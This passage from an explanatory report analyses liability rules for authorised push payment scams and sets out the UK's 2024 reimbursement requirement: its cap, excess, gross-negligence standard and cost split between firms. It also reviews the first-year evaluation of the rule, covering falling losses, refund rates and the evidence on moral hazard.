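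Splitting the loss between the firms can lower the combined cost of fraud and precautions. Suppose the receiving firm could also halve the 2% risk by screening the mule's account, at £3 per payment. If the sending firm bears the whole loss, it buys its own £6 check, and losses and precautions together cost £16. If the firms split the loss, the receiving firm screens the account because spending £3 saves it £5, and the total falls to £13. The sending firm's check is then no longer worth buying, because halving the remaining 1% risk would save the two firms only £5 between them. Putting the whole loss on the receiving firm would work equally well here, but a regulator would have to know in advance that this firm had the cheaper precaution. A split protects against choosing the wrong firm, as long as some precautions cost less than half the loss they prevent.

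Firms could in principle fix the problem themselves. If the sending firm's check saves the receiving firm £5, the receiving firm could pay part of the £6. But the regulator has ordered more than 300 British firms to offer payee name checks, and separate deals between all of them would be impractical, so shared rules or direct requirements are more realistic. Holmstrom's problem is also less serious when someone can observe care directly, and a regulator can see whether a firm checks names much more easily than an employer can see an employee's mental effort.

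### Comparing the rules

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compares the two main ways of making someone pay for an accident. Under strict liability, a firm pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take due care. A common definition, named after the American judge Learned Hand, is that due care means taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Due care therefore includes the £6 check, which prevents £10 of expected loss.

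Shavell also asks whether businesses would take care without any liability. If customers knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them, they would avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant gains nothing by being cleaner than its rivals, because customers can't tell that it is. Bank customers are mostly in the second position, since few people choose a bank for its scam detection. In 2023 the Payment Systems Regulator was preparing to publish firm-by-firm figures on APP fraud, which could make comparison easier, but customers would have to read the figures and care enough to switch.

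The table below applies several liability rules to the same £1,000 payment, assuming that one firm could buy the £6 check and that buying it counts as due care under negligence.

| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the check | Firm's expected cost with the check | Does it buy the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | £0 | £6 | No |
| Strict liability | £20 | £16 | Yes |
| Half of the loss | £10 | £11 | No |
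| Negligence | £20 | £6 | Yes |
| Strict liability with a £100 deductible | £18 | £15 | Yes |
| Strict liability with a £500 cap | £10 | £11 | No |

An advantage of strict liability is that nobody outside the firm needs to know which checks are worthwhile. The firm has the data, and it gains from any precaution that saves more than it costs, including ones no regulator has thought of. If it can borrow or raise capital, it should buy a check that costs £6 and saves £10, however much it spent on refunds last year. Some firms told the Payment Systems Regulator that refunds would use up the money for prevention, which could be true of a small firm short of cash.

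A right to a full refund gives customers less financial reason to be careful. Two people could also stage a scam in which one sends the other £1,000 and then claims it back from the bank. The regulator did not expect such false claims to increase materially. The accomplice needs an account that can be traced to someone, so the pair run some risk of being caught, but firms that refund quickly have little time to investigate.

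Strict liability may also lead firms to refuse customers. If an account earns a bank £30 a year and the bank expects to pay £40 a year in refunds on it, the bank does better by closing it. Ten of the 45 respondents who commented on the regulator's analysis warned that vulnerable people could lose accounts or services this way. Refusing business can be efficient when its costs exceed its benefits, but the bank counts only its own £30 as a benefit and ignores the account's value to the customer, who may be unable to receive wages without it. Receiving firms have a similar reason to turn away people who resemble mules but aren't, such as recent arrivals with little financial history.

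The remaining cost ends up in prices or profits. Refunding every scam payment that British victims sent over Faster Payments in 2025 would have cost roughly 9 pence per payment on the system, excluding administrative costs. In Shavell's model, a price that includes expected losses leads customers to buy the right amount of a risky service. A flat charge on payments would do this badly, because someone sending £20 to their sister would pay the same 9 pence as someone sending £5,000 to a seller they met yesterday. Most British customers also pay nothing per transfer, so they may not notice the cost.

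In the United States, a critic of refund duties quoted in American Banker's *Banks point to law enforcement for solutions in combating P2P fraud* predicted that banks would start charging for payments that are now free, slow them down and exclude some users. These effects are possible, but the rule is sometimes meant to slow payments. It makes sense to weigh the harm a delay causes against the losses it prevents.

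How a liability rule affects prices also depends on who else can invest in prevention. Creti and Verdier (2014), in *Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, model a payment platform whose merchants can buy fraud detection. When consumers are not liable, the platform charges merchants less to encourage them to invest, and the division of losses that is most profitable for the platform is also best for society. This result lends some support to refunds, but it is difficult to apply to APP scams because the recipient, who takes the merchant's place in the model, may be the criminal.

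Under a **negligence** rule, customers have more reason to take care, because they bear the loss whenever the firm took the required precautions. Staging a scam becomes less profitable, because a customer and an accomplice would gain only if the firm was also negligent. Firms that take the required precautions can keep risky customers, and their prices include the cost of those precautions but not the remaining losses. Shavell shows that this works well if customers judge the remaining risk correctly. If they underestimate it, they use the service too much. In payments, they would make too many transfers to strangers when a card would have been safer.

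A negligence rule also requires someone to define due care, which is its greatest weakness. A firm that has installed every required check has no financial reason to invent another. If the list of required checks is out of date, criminals will design scams that pass them. Honest victims also have to show that a bank's systems were inadequate without being able to see those systems.

Lawmakers can combine the two rules by making firms strictly liable unless the customer was careless. Britain's standard of caution, the care customers must take to keep their right to a refund, works this way. Shavell finds that strict liability with such a defense is the only one of his rules that works when customers misjudge the risk, because the price they pay includes that risk and they still have to be careful. He makes an exception for durable goods, such as a lawn mower, which people buy once and then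 use as often as they like. A bank account with free transfers is similar, since the customer has to take care with each payment but has no reason to make fewer risky ones.

Calabresi and Hirschoff identify another problem with a complete defense. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. If a careless victim gets nothing, the injurer may skip the $5 precaution, knowing that the victim will either spend $50 or bear the loss. Similarly, a bank could choose not to hold a suspicious payment because it has shown the customer a warning and can blame them for ignoring it. The Payment Systems Regulator (2023) reported that some respondents to its consultation said firms were already using exceptions in the voluntary code in ways that reinforced victim blaming. To avoid this, a rule could deny refunds only when the customer could have prevented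 the fraud more cheaply than the bank.

**A deductible**, called an "excess" in Britain, is the amount the victim must bear on each claim. It leaves customers some reason to be careful and makes small false claims pointless. It also slightly lowers the cost of serving risky customers and the amount firms need to recover through prices. The Payment Systems Regulator calculated that a £100 excess would exempt firms from reimbursing almost a quarter of claims. That saves paperwork, but it also removes firms' liability for scams below £100, which could become more common if AI makes small thefts profitable.

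**A cap** limits how much a firm has to refund. It gives customers a strong reason to be careful with payments above the cap, but no reason to be careful with smaller ones. It also limits the size of each false claim, though dishonest customers could make several. Small firms benefit most, because a single large claim could otherwise threaten their survival. A cap should make them more willing to take on customers who move large sums, and it keeps prices lower. The Payment Systems Regulator acknowledged in 2023 that excesses and caps could weaken firms' incentives to prevent fraud and recover money. When it later proposed a lower cap, in *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024), it said that firms would still have incentives to invest in prevention. These statements are compatible because a cap leaves firms' incentives unchanged for payments below it.

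As insurance, a cap is worse than a deductible. People can usually absorb a loss of £100 and mainly need protection against losing everything. A deductible leaves them with a small loss, while a cap leaves them with any amount above the limit. Combining a fairly high cap with a modest deductible reduces their exposure to large losses, and firms still bear most of the loss on typical payments.

### Whether refunds make customers careless

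Some payment firms opposed mandatory refunds because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. They also warned that criminals would exploit this protection, for example by reminding hesitant victims that the bank will refund them if anything goes wrong.

A hypothetical buyer sees a concert ticket for £200. A real one would be worth £220 to her, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller is a fraud. If she would bear the loss herself, the purchase is worth –£24 to her on average, so she doesn't buy. With a full refund it is worth £16, so she takes a risk she would otherwise avoid, which is moral hazard. A £100 deductible removes the moral hazard by lowering the value to –£4, so she again doesn't buy.

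Now suppose the seller has convinced her that the ticket is real. She puts the chance of fraud at zero, so she buys it whatever the refund rule. A financial incentive can't influence a decision in which the person sees no risk. In Shavell's model, customers can misjudge the expected loss, perceiving it as (1 + λ) times its true size. A victim who suspects nothing has a λ of –1, so her perceived loss is zero. Shavell also treats an accident as one-sided when a change in liability would have little effect on what victims do, as when a surgeon performs the wrong procedure on an anaesthetized patient. The target of a good impersonation scam is in a similar position to that patient.

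Neither buyer represents all victims. Moral hazard should be strongest in purchase scams, where people often have doubts but take a chance on a bargain. These made up 71% of British APP cases in 2025 but only about a fifth of the money lost. Deductibles are also most effective there, since £100 is a large part of a typical loss. A £100 deductible will hardly deter someone about to transfer £50,000 to a fake investment fund, who in most cases doesn't expect to lose anything.

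A warning can give customers a reason to consider who would bear the loss by making them doubt the payment. If a bank tells a customer that a payment looks like an investment scam, their estimate of the risk may rise from zero to 30%, and the liability rule can then affect their decision. This is the best argument for tying refunds to how customers respond to warnings, but it depends on the warnings being specific and rare. Axiom Economics' *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, a report for the regulator, finds that people get used to warnings and stop responding to them. A warning may also fail to create doubt if the criminal has told the victim to expect it.

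Without a refund, people would have more reason to learn about scams such as bank impersonation before they are targeted, which gives the moral hazard argument some support. But the financial incentive is small with or without refunds. British APP losses in 2025 came to roughly £10 per adult, which is not enough to make most people spend an afternoon studying fraud.

People who expect a refund still have reasons to avoid being scammed. Victims have to report the crime and wait for the money, and many feel ashamed. In romance scams, they also lose someone they thought they loved. Shavell notes that his result favoring strict liability applies only to harm that money can compensate. A refund doesn't undo the other harms of a scam, but those harms limit how careless the prospect of a refund is likely to make people.

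## The UK reimbursement requirement and how a claim is paid

Britain's rule makes payment providers strictly liable unless the customer was grossly negligent. Providers may deduct up to £100 from a claim, and reimbursement is capped at £85,000 per claim.

### From a voluntary code to a legal duty

In May 2019, several large banks adopted the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which industry and consumer representatives had drawn up in a group convened by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Members promised to look for scams, give effective warnings and refund victims unless an exception applied, such as the customer taking too little notice of a warning. The victim's own bank generally bore the cost. By 2022, the code covered about 90% of relevant transactions.

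A victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on where they banked. Code members refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses in 2023, and firms outside the code refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics. The 17% excludes TSB, a bank that never joined the code but had guaranteed fraud refunds since 2019. Including TSB raises the figure for non-members to 48%, which weakens the comparison as evidence for a mandatory rule. The differences among banks that promised refunds are stronger evidence, because their refund rates ranged from 49% to 85% of losses. The Payment Systems Regulator also noted in 2023 that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, was deciding about half of APP fraud complaints in the customer's favor.

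In the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, Parliament ordered the regulator to write a refund rule for Faster Payments. The regulator required Pay.UK to add the rule to the system's rulebook and directed participating firms to follow it, including small ones that connect through a larger bank. The rule applies to payments made since 7 October 2024. The Bank of England adopted very similar rules for CHAPS, a system for large same-day payments.

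The final rule is less generous in some ways than the regulator's 2022 proposal, which would have required refunds within 48 hours and set no upper limit, but excluded claims below £100. The final rule gives firms five business days to pay, caps refunds, and replaces the £100 threshold with an optional £100 excess on each claim.

### From the report to the decision

A victim starts a claim by telling the sending firm what happened and identifying at least one payment. The sending firm must then alert the receiving firm within two business hours, which Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) define as hours between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days. If a victim calls at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the alert is not due until 11 a.m. on Monday, which gives the criminal the whole weekend to empty the mule account. Firms have a reason to act sooner, since any money they recover reduces what the scam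 costs them.

The receiving firm has until the end of the third business day to send evidence, such as information about the account. The sending firm alone decides the claim. It may refund the customer before hearing from the receiving firm, but if the claim then proves ineligible, it cannot ask that firm to contribute.

The victim has 13 months from the last payment in the scam to report it. Someone who first paid a romance scammer in January 2025 and last paid in March 2026 has until April 2027 to claim for all the payments. But someone who makes a single transfer for a fake two-year bond, and discovers the fraud when the bond fails to pay out, has missed the deadline.

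The sending firm normally has five business days to assess the claim and pay. It can "stop the clock" while it waits for information, for example to find out whether the customer was vulnerable, check that a claims company really represents them, or investigate evidence that the customer is lying. It can do this as often as necessary, but it must decide by the end of the 35th business day, about seven weeks after the report. According to Pay.UK's *FPS Rules clarification* (2024), the 35-day count continues while the five-day clock is stopped. Firms resolved 84% of claims within five business days in the rule's first nine months, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR publishes one-year impact of APP reimbursement policy on victims* (2025).

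A customer who disagrees with the decision can complain to the Ombudsman. If the Ombudsman orders a refund after the sending firm has closed the claim, the sending firm pays all of it, because the receiving firm no longer owes a contribution. On a £10,000 loss, accepting the claim costs the sending firm about £5,000, while rejecting it and losing at the Ombudsman could cost about £10,000. A firm that cared only about money would therefore reject a doubtful claim if it thought the customer had less than an even chance of both complaining and winning. Customers who accept the first refusal are less well protected than those who complain.

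### Gross negligence and vulnerable customers

The standard of caution requires customers to take account of warnings from their bank or the police, report a suspected scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about the claim and, if asked, agree to a police report. A firm can refuse a refund on this ground only if it proves that the customer failed in one of these duties through gross negligence. The PSR's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) interprets gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness", which is more serious than ordinary negligence. Firms may not use their terms and conditions to make customers prove that they were careful.

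Of the four duties, only the one about warnings has much to do with how the customer behaves before paying. A warning counts only if it is specific and clearly assesses how likely the payment is to be a scam, so a general notice about fraud does not qualify. If a customer sends £800 to a stranger for an implausibly cheap laptop without receiving such a warning, the bank cannot refuse the refund merely because the purchase was foolish.

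This partly addresses the problem that Calabresi and Hirschoff identified, in which a firm skips a cheap precaution because it can blame the victim. The bank has to give a good warning before it can blame the customer for ignoring one. It could still warn the customer and send the money when holding the payment would have been safer. However, customers only have to "have regard to" a warning, so someone who considered it and was then persuaded by a skilled scammer can reasonably argue that they met the standard.

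The standard of caution and the excess do not apply to vulnerable customers. The PSR uses the definition from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of financial firms' conduct, which describes a vulnerable customer as someone "especially susceptible to harm" because of their personal circumstances. Vulnerability can be temporary, but it must have materially affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam. A recent bereavement might qualify someone who fell for a romance scam but make no difference to a claim over a fake invoice.

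Vulnerable customers are exempt from the excess and the standard of caution because both are meant to encourage care. If illness or grief prevents someone from being more careful, the threat of losing a refund cannot change what they do, and withholding the refund only adds to the harm. The cap still applies to vulnerable customers, which is harder to justify on these grounds, but it is meant to limit firms' costs.

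### How the firms divide the cost

The sending firm pays the customer first and then claims half from the receiving firm, which has five business days to pay. The table applies the rules to losses of £10,000 and £100,000.

| Loss and treatment of the excess | Victim receives | Victim bears | Sending firm pays | Receiving firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000, full excess | £9,900 | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
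| £10,000, bank waives the excess | £10,000 | £0 | £5,050 | £4,950 |
| £10,000, vulnerable victim | £10,000 | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| £100,000, full excess | £84,900 | £15,100 | £42,450 | £42,450 |
| £100,000, vulnerable victim | £85,000 | £15,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |

A bank that chooses to waive the excess bears the whole £100 itself. When the victim is vulnerable, the bank must waive the excess, so the receiving firm pays half of the full amount, as the PSR's *Policy clarifications* confirm.

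For the £100,000 loss, the firm applies the cap first and then subtracts the excess, so the victim receives £84,900. The PSR's *Specific Requirement 1* (2024), the legal instrument behind the rules, defines the refund as the value of the claim up to the maximum, less any excess. Subtracting the excess first would leave £99,900, still above the cap, and the victim would receive £85,000. The cap and the excess apply to the claim as a whole, however many payments it includes. If the victim later remembers another payment in the same scam, the firm opens a linked claim but doesn't deduct a second excess or reset the £85,000 cap.

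If the money went to several firms, they split the receiving side's half of the reimbursement in proportion to what each received. For a £10,000 scam with the full excess deducted, a firm that received £7,000 would pay £3,465 and one that received £3,000 would pay £1,485.

Only the firms that received money directly from the victim contribute. If a mule passes the money on to an account at another bank, that bank owes nothing, even if it could have frozen the money. This weakens its incentive to look for mules who receive money from other mules. But a bank cannot know in advance which of its mules will receive money directly from a victim, and checks that find one type of mule should often find the other.

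How recovered money is divided depends on when it arrives. If the receiving firm returns the money before the victim is refunded, all of it goes to the victim. If the money arrives after the refund, the two firms split it equally until they have recovered their costs, and the victim gets whatever remains. Suppose the receiving firm recovers £20,000 after the victim of the £100,000 scam has received £84,900. Each firm gets £10,000 and the victim gets nothing, despite still being £15,100 short.

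### Why the cap fell from £415,000 to £85,000

In December 2023, the PSR set the reimbursement cap at £415,000, which it says matched the most the Ombudsman could award at the time. On 4 September 2024, about a month before the rule took effect, it proposed lowering the cap to £85,000, then the limit on the UK's deposit guarantee. It gave people two weeks to respond and announced the cut a week after the deadline.

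Of more than 250,000 cases in 2023, 411 involved losses above £85,000 and 18 involved losses above £415,000, according to FStech's *PSR proposes U-turn on APP reimbursement cap*. Lowering the cap from £415,000 to £85,000 therefore reduced the maximum refund in about one case in 600. It affected a larger share of the money lost, since the regulator estimated that the lower cap would cover about 90% of the total.

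Supporters of the cut argued that a single large claim could exceed the minimum capital of some e-money firms, which hold customers' balances without being banks. Under the old cap, a receiving firm's half of one claim could have reached £207,500, compared with £42,500 now. Some also warned that large liabilities would discourage investment in new payment companies. Firms could not easily protect themselves by limiting the size of each transfer, because almost all the scams above £85,000 involved several payments.

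The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) describes 147 responses, of which 120 favored keeping the higher cap. That majority came from the 100 individual consumers who responded, while organizations were evenly split. Opponents of the lower cap argued that it would give firms less reason to scrutinize large payments. They also expected more victims to take their remaining losses to the Ombudsman, which could leave the sending firm to cover those losses alone and reduce the share paid by the firm that held the mule account. Rocio Concha of Which? said the regulator had "caved into a lobbying campaign", according to City AM's *Regulator confirms U-turn on maximum amount banks must refund fraud victims*.

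The regulator acknowledged that it had no new evidence on how likely firms were to fail, and described its decision as precautionary. The risk to small firms was plausible, but the lower cap also protects large banks that could easily pay a £415,000 claim. Lowering the cap only for small firms would have addressed that risk more precisely. The regulator rejected this option because it would distort incentives and could not be ready in time. Criminals might also have moved their mule accounts to the firms with the lower cap.

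### Payments outside the rule

The rule protects individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. The payment must go between two UK accounts over Faster Payments or CHAPS, and the victim must not control the receiving account. Most of the exclusions follow from these conditions.

International payments fall outside the rule because the receiving account is not in the UK. The rule also excludes transfers between two customers of the same bank, because they do not pass through Faster Payments and the regulator has no power over them. In 2023, the regulator nevertheless said that banks should refund victims of same-bank fraud in the same way.

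**Transfers between a person's own accounts** do not qualify for reimbursement, because the person still controls the money. Suppose a scammer persuades someone to move savings from bank A to their own account at bank B, and then to pay a mule at bank C. Only the payment from B to C counts, so B and C share the refund and A pays nothing. A transfer to an account in the victim's name can still qualify if a criminal opened the account and the victim cannot make payments from it.

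**Crypto exchanges** create a larger gap in coverage. A victim typically sends pounds to their own account at an exchange, buys cryptocurrency and sends it to the criminal. The victim controls the account that receives the pounds, and the cryptocurrency does not travel over Faster Payments, so neither transfer qualifies for reimbursement. By adding this step, an investment scammer can remove both payment firms' duty to refund a £10,000 loss.

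**Civil disputes** are disagreements with a genuine seller about goods or services. If a builder takes a £5,000 deposit and then goes bankrupt, the customer has a claim against the business but not under the refund rule. If the builder never intended to do the work, it is an APP scam. The two cases can look identical to the customer and the sending firm, so the receiving firm's records can help tell them apart. Years of payments for timber and wages suggest a failed business, while an account opened last month from which every deposit is immediately transferred suggests fraud.

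Customers also have no claim under this rule if they made the payment for an unlawful purpose or took part in the fraud. The rule does not cover payments that a criminal sends after taking control of someone's account, but the victim may have the stronger right to a refund that applies to unauthorized payments.

### Changes in 2026

Pay.UK's latest rulebook, dated May 2026, clarifies what happens when one victim's money passes through another victim's account. The second victim may unknowingly send the criminal both their own money and someone else's. Anti-money-laundering laws can then limit the refund.

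An evaluation published in July 2026 found that victims were still getting inconsistent outcomes because of the rule's scope, limits and exceptions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). In December 2026, the PSR plans to consult formally on changes, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap*. The consultation will cover claims that firms cannot resolve within 35 business days and the treatment of "returns from investment", presumably money that a fake investment scheme paid back to the victim to keep them investing. The PSR also plans to consult on collecting annual data about the platforms and services that scammers use most.

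The government announced plans in March 2025 to merge the PSR into the FCA. The merger would change who sets the cap and the excess but would not by itself change what firms owe victims, because the refund rules are part of the Faster Payments rulebook.

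## What the UK requirement did in its first year

Frontier Economics, the consultancy the regulator hired to evaluate the reimbursement requirement, estimates that annual losses to APP scams over Faster Payments were about 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Firms also refunded a larger share of losses. But fraud grew in payments that the rule does not cover. Because the rule applied to every firm at once, nobody can say precisely how much of the fall in losses it caused.

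### Measuring the fall

The regulator used its legal powers to collect monthly data from 23 payment firms, which handle about 95% of Faster Payments. Frontier Economics added a voluntary survey, which drew 15 responses, and 25 interviews with payment firms, trade bodies, consumer groups and others. It compared April to December 2023 with the rule's first 12 months, October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the nine months in between as a transition because firms may have started preparing once the regulator published the final rule in December 2023.

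The comparison uses a regression of this form:

monthly losses = 2023 level + *a* × transition + *b* × rule in force + summer adjustments

"Transition" and "rule in force" equal 1 in the months they describe and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the average monthly difference between the rule's first year and 2023. The summer adjustments are separate terms for June, July, August and September, when losses tend to peak. Those four months make up almost half of the 2023 period but only a third of the later one, so without the adjustments, 2023 losses would look too high by comparison. The estimated fall is £7.7 million a month without the adjustments and £6.1 million a month, or £73 million a year, with them.

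Moving the start of the transition by about three months either way puts the monthly fall in losses between £5.5 million and £7.0 million. A difference this large would be very unlikely if losses only varied at random (p < 0.0001). However, the data cover only 30 months, and neighboring months tend to be alike, which can make a result look more certain than it is. Faster Payments also grew over the period, so losses fell more steeply relative to the money sent, from £181 per £1 million before the rule to £116 after it.

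The number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, and then rose to 44,600 a month by June 2025, more than at the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams and, to a lesser extent, advance fee scams, which include fake job offers. Some firms said that criminals were getting victims to split large payments into small ones that would not trigger checks. AI could also increase the number of small scams by making conversations with victims cheaper, but the firms' data cannot show how criminals ran the scams.

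### Why claims rose while measured scams fell

UK Finance reports that consumer losses over Faster Payments rose 20%, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. This seems to contradict the evaluation, but the two sources date scams differently. If someone bought a fake bond in early 2024 and discovered the fraud in 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025 and Frontier Economics counts it in 2024. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to data from Refundee, a company that helps victims make claims.

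Grouping scams by the date of payment creates a different problem, because many recent scams have not yet been reported. To compare periods fairly, the evaluation counts only losses that victims reported within six months. These made up about 80% of total losses for 2023.

The different dates explain part of the contradiction. When Frontier Economics sorted its data by claim date, claims were 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. UK Finance's figures, excluding investment scams, rose 21%. The similar results are reassuring about the data, but because UK Finance's increase excludes investment scams, slow investment claims are not the only reason for the rise. People usually notice a purchase scam when the goods fail to arrive, so a rise in those claims should reflect recent scams.

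A rebound during 2025 could explain much of the rest. The first-year average includes the low months just after the rule began, so it would hide a later increase. UK Finance reported that total APP losses were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, which fits this explanation, although its figures include payments abroad and some old investment scams.

The six-month limit may also exaggerate the fall. If criminals moved toward scams that victims discover slowly, the count would miss more of the losses in the later period. The firms supplied their data between December 2025 and February 2026, before victims of scams in September 2025 had had six months to report them.

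### Whether the rule caused the fall

Frontier Economics had no group of firms outside the rule to use as a comparison, so it looked at whether fraud fell most where the rule created the largest new cost. Receiving firms had previously paid almost nothing toward refunds, but the rule made them pay half of each one, so firms with many mule accounts faced the largest new cost.

In 2023, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to the payments they handled. The table shows how these fraud rates changed.

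| Fraud rate | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, with no fall at some firms |
| Scam money sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

An incentive effect would produce this pattern, but some of it would appear even if the rule did nothing. A firm can rank among the worst in one year partly because of bad luck, such as a few very large scams, and its rate will then tend to fall the next year, an effect called regression to the mean. The evaluation is vulnerable to this because it ranked firms using the same nine months it used as the baseline, and selected some firms for their high fraud rates in the regulator's 2023 data. Frontier Economics also warns that rates at small firms can be volatile.

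Regression to the mean should also push up the rates of firms that had been lucky. That may have happened with money sent, but none of the 19 firms with usable data had a clear rise in the rate of scam money received. Luck at individual firms also can't easily explain the fall in the total, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out across 95% of the market. And 2023 wasn't an unusually bad year overall. Consumers lost £460 million to APP scams, compared with £485 million in 2022. The improvement among receiving firms is therefore probably real, though luck may explain part of the most extreme reductions.

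Payee name checks may also have reduced fraud. The regulator extended them in October 2023 and October 2024, raising their coverage from about 90% of Faster Payments to about 99%. Frontier Economics argues that the checks probably had most of their effect before 2023, because the largest banks began introducing them in 2020. This argument is convincing for the national total but less so for the comparison between firms, because the late adopters were outside the largest banking groups and some may be the same firms whose fraud rates fell most. A law allowing firms to hold suspicious payments for longer also took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the refund rule, so the effects of the two are nearly impossible to separate.

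The results for scam money sent fit the incentive explanation less well. Members of the old voluntary code already refunded most losses, so the rule should have had more effect on other firms. But the rate fell at eight of 11 code members and rose clearly at none, while it fell at five of eight other firms and rose at three. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the results don't support the idea that the sending firms whose liability increased most also improved their checks most.

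Interviews provide better evidence of how the rule changed decisions. One firm outside the code expected its losses to rise from a small amount to £15–20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review that resulted in new detection models, holds on suspicious payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. The firm called its financial exposure "the main driver behind the investment", and its losses were about half what it had forecast. A large code member said it had already planned its checks on outgoing payments, but that the 50:50 split strengthened the case for finding mule accounts. These accounts are more believable because payment firms have little to gain from overstating the effect of a rule that costs them money.

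The regulator's other policy, publishing each large bank's fraud and refund figures, seems to have had little effect. Most firms used the figures only to compare themselves with rivals, and banks with poor results did not lose noticeably more customers.

The rule probably caused a substantial part of the fall, mainly by making receiving firms look for money mules. The Payment Systems Regulator attributed the whole reduction to the policy when it announced the results, but Frontier Economics says it cannot be definitive about the size of the effect.

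### Refund rates of 65%, 88% and 97%

All three percentages describe refunds under the new rule, but they measure shares of different totals.

| Refund rate | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 65% | The value of all confirmed APP scams over Faster Payments, including many that the rule does not cover |
| 88% | Claims that firms had judged at least partly eligible |
| 97% | "Claims in-scope of the policy", in the regulator's words |

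The 65% is the more useful figure for a victim wondering how much people typically get back. It includes losses that firms did not have to refund, such as amounts above the cap and, at most firms, payments to crypto exchanges. The 88% shows whether firms pay once they accept that a claim qualifies.

The 97% is harder to interpret because the Payment Systems Regulator does not define it further. Frontier Economics defines an "in-scope claim" as any claim a firm has recorded for assessment, before the firm decides whether to pay. The 97% cannot be a share of those claims, because firms reject about 3% of them by value for lack of caution and reject others as civil disputes. The regulator is probably leaving out rejected claims. Its figure may differ from the 88% because it covers a different period or counts claims instead of pounds.

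Even the 65% overstates what victims as a group recover. It leaves out claims that firms reject as civil disputes, which amount to £16 for every £100 of confirmed scams. It also leaves out people who never claim. In a January 2025 survey for the regulator, 49% of victims had not tried to get their money back, often because they did not know they could.

Whether refunds improved also depends on what is counted. In Frontier Economics' data, the refund rate rose from 54% before the rule to 65% in January to September 2025. UK Finance's figures for personal customers show 68% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, but they include transfers within the same bank and treat crypto payments and recovered money differently. The increase is therefore good evidence about Faster Payments, but not about all APP scam losses.

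Little of the refunded money came from criminals. Receiving firms returned 16% of the value of eligible claims, and sent back at least some money in 28% of cases. The share of value returned was 19% for large code members and 5% to 6% for small firms, which may be slower to spot a scam and alert the receiving firm. No comparable figure exists from before the rule, so the evaluation cannot show whether recovery improved.

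The rule gives firms only a limited incentive to recover money after paying a refund. If a receiving firm then freezes £1,000 of the proceeds, it normally must split the money equally with the sending firm. The receiving firm will therefore spend at most £500 on recovering the money, even though the two firms together would gain from spending up to £1,000. This is the shared-loss problem in Holmstrom's model, applied to recovery instead of prevention. Firms also reported fewer new measures to stop criminals moving money onward than to stop scam payments being sent or received.

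### Differences between firms

Refunds still depend heavily on where the victim banks. After the rule took effect, code members refunded 73% of confirmed losses on average, up from 64%, and other firms refunded 35%, up from 16%. Individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%. Some of this gap comes from record-keeping, because firms differ in whether they count crypto payments as scams and one left small refunds out of its data.

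Firms also apply the rules differently, according to Frontier Economics. The share of claimants they classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38%. Code members deducted the optional excess from 53% of claims, compared with 93% at other firms. Five firms rejected about 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others rejected 2% or less. Any differences between the banks' customers are probably too small to explain gaps this wide. Complaints to the Ombudsman also suggest inconsistency. Most firms had one or two for every 100 claims, but four firms outside the code had between four and 13.

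Lowering the cap from £415,000 to £85,000 has so far had less effect than the regulator expected. In the first year, firms in the sample received 108 eligible claims above £85,000. They voluntarily refunded £2.9 million of the £8.2 million above the cap. Under the original cap, victims would have received another £4.9 million, well below the £30 million a year the regulator predicted. The difference between the actual and predicted figures will probably narrow as victims discover investment scams from that year, since these tend to be the largest.

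### Evidence on moral hazard

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds had made customers less careful, but its data could have missed a moderate effect.

Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not met the standard of caution. This low rate may reflect the difficulty of proving gross negligence more than how careful customers are. Most large firms rejected less than 1% of claims on this ground, while one firm outside the code rejected 28%. The most common reason was that the customer had not answered the firm's questions after reporting the scam, which does not concern how careful the customer was before paying. Firms did not record these rejections before October 2024, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

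Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value. This is a minimum, because a well-prepared false claim looks like a real one. In a separate survey of 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, and their value rose from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. The entire increase in value came from medium and large firms outside the code. Those firms had only recently started refunding most eligible victims, so they may have become more attractive targets, or they may have begun looking harder for false claims.

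Only 24% of people knew about the rule in January 2025, which limits how much it could have encouraged risk-taking in its first few months. But people may still assume that banks refund fraud, or hear from the scammer that they do. Among people whose bank had refunded them before, 53% were confident of getting their money back, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims. If confidence makes people careless, the effect could grow as more victims receive refunds. So far, repeat claims have risen no faster than before the rule.

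The number of payments in purchase scams, where moral hazard should be most visible, has risen by more than 10% since the rule took effect. One firm blamed refunds, describing customers who no longer check a seller before buying expensive trainers. But criminals could also be switching to smaller scams to avoid checks on large payments. A better test of whether refunds make customers less careful would compare purchase scams at otherwise similar firms that do and do not deduct the £100 excess.

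### Displacement to payments outside the rule

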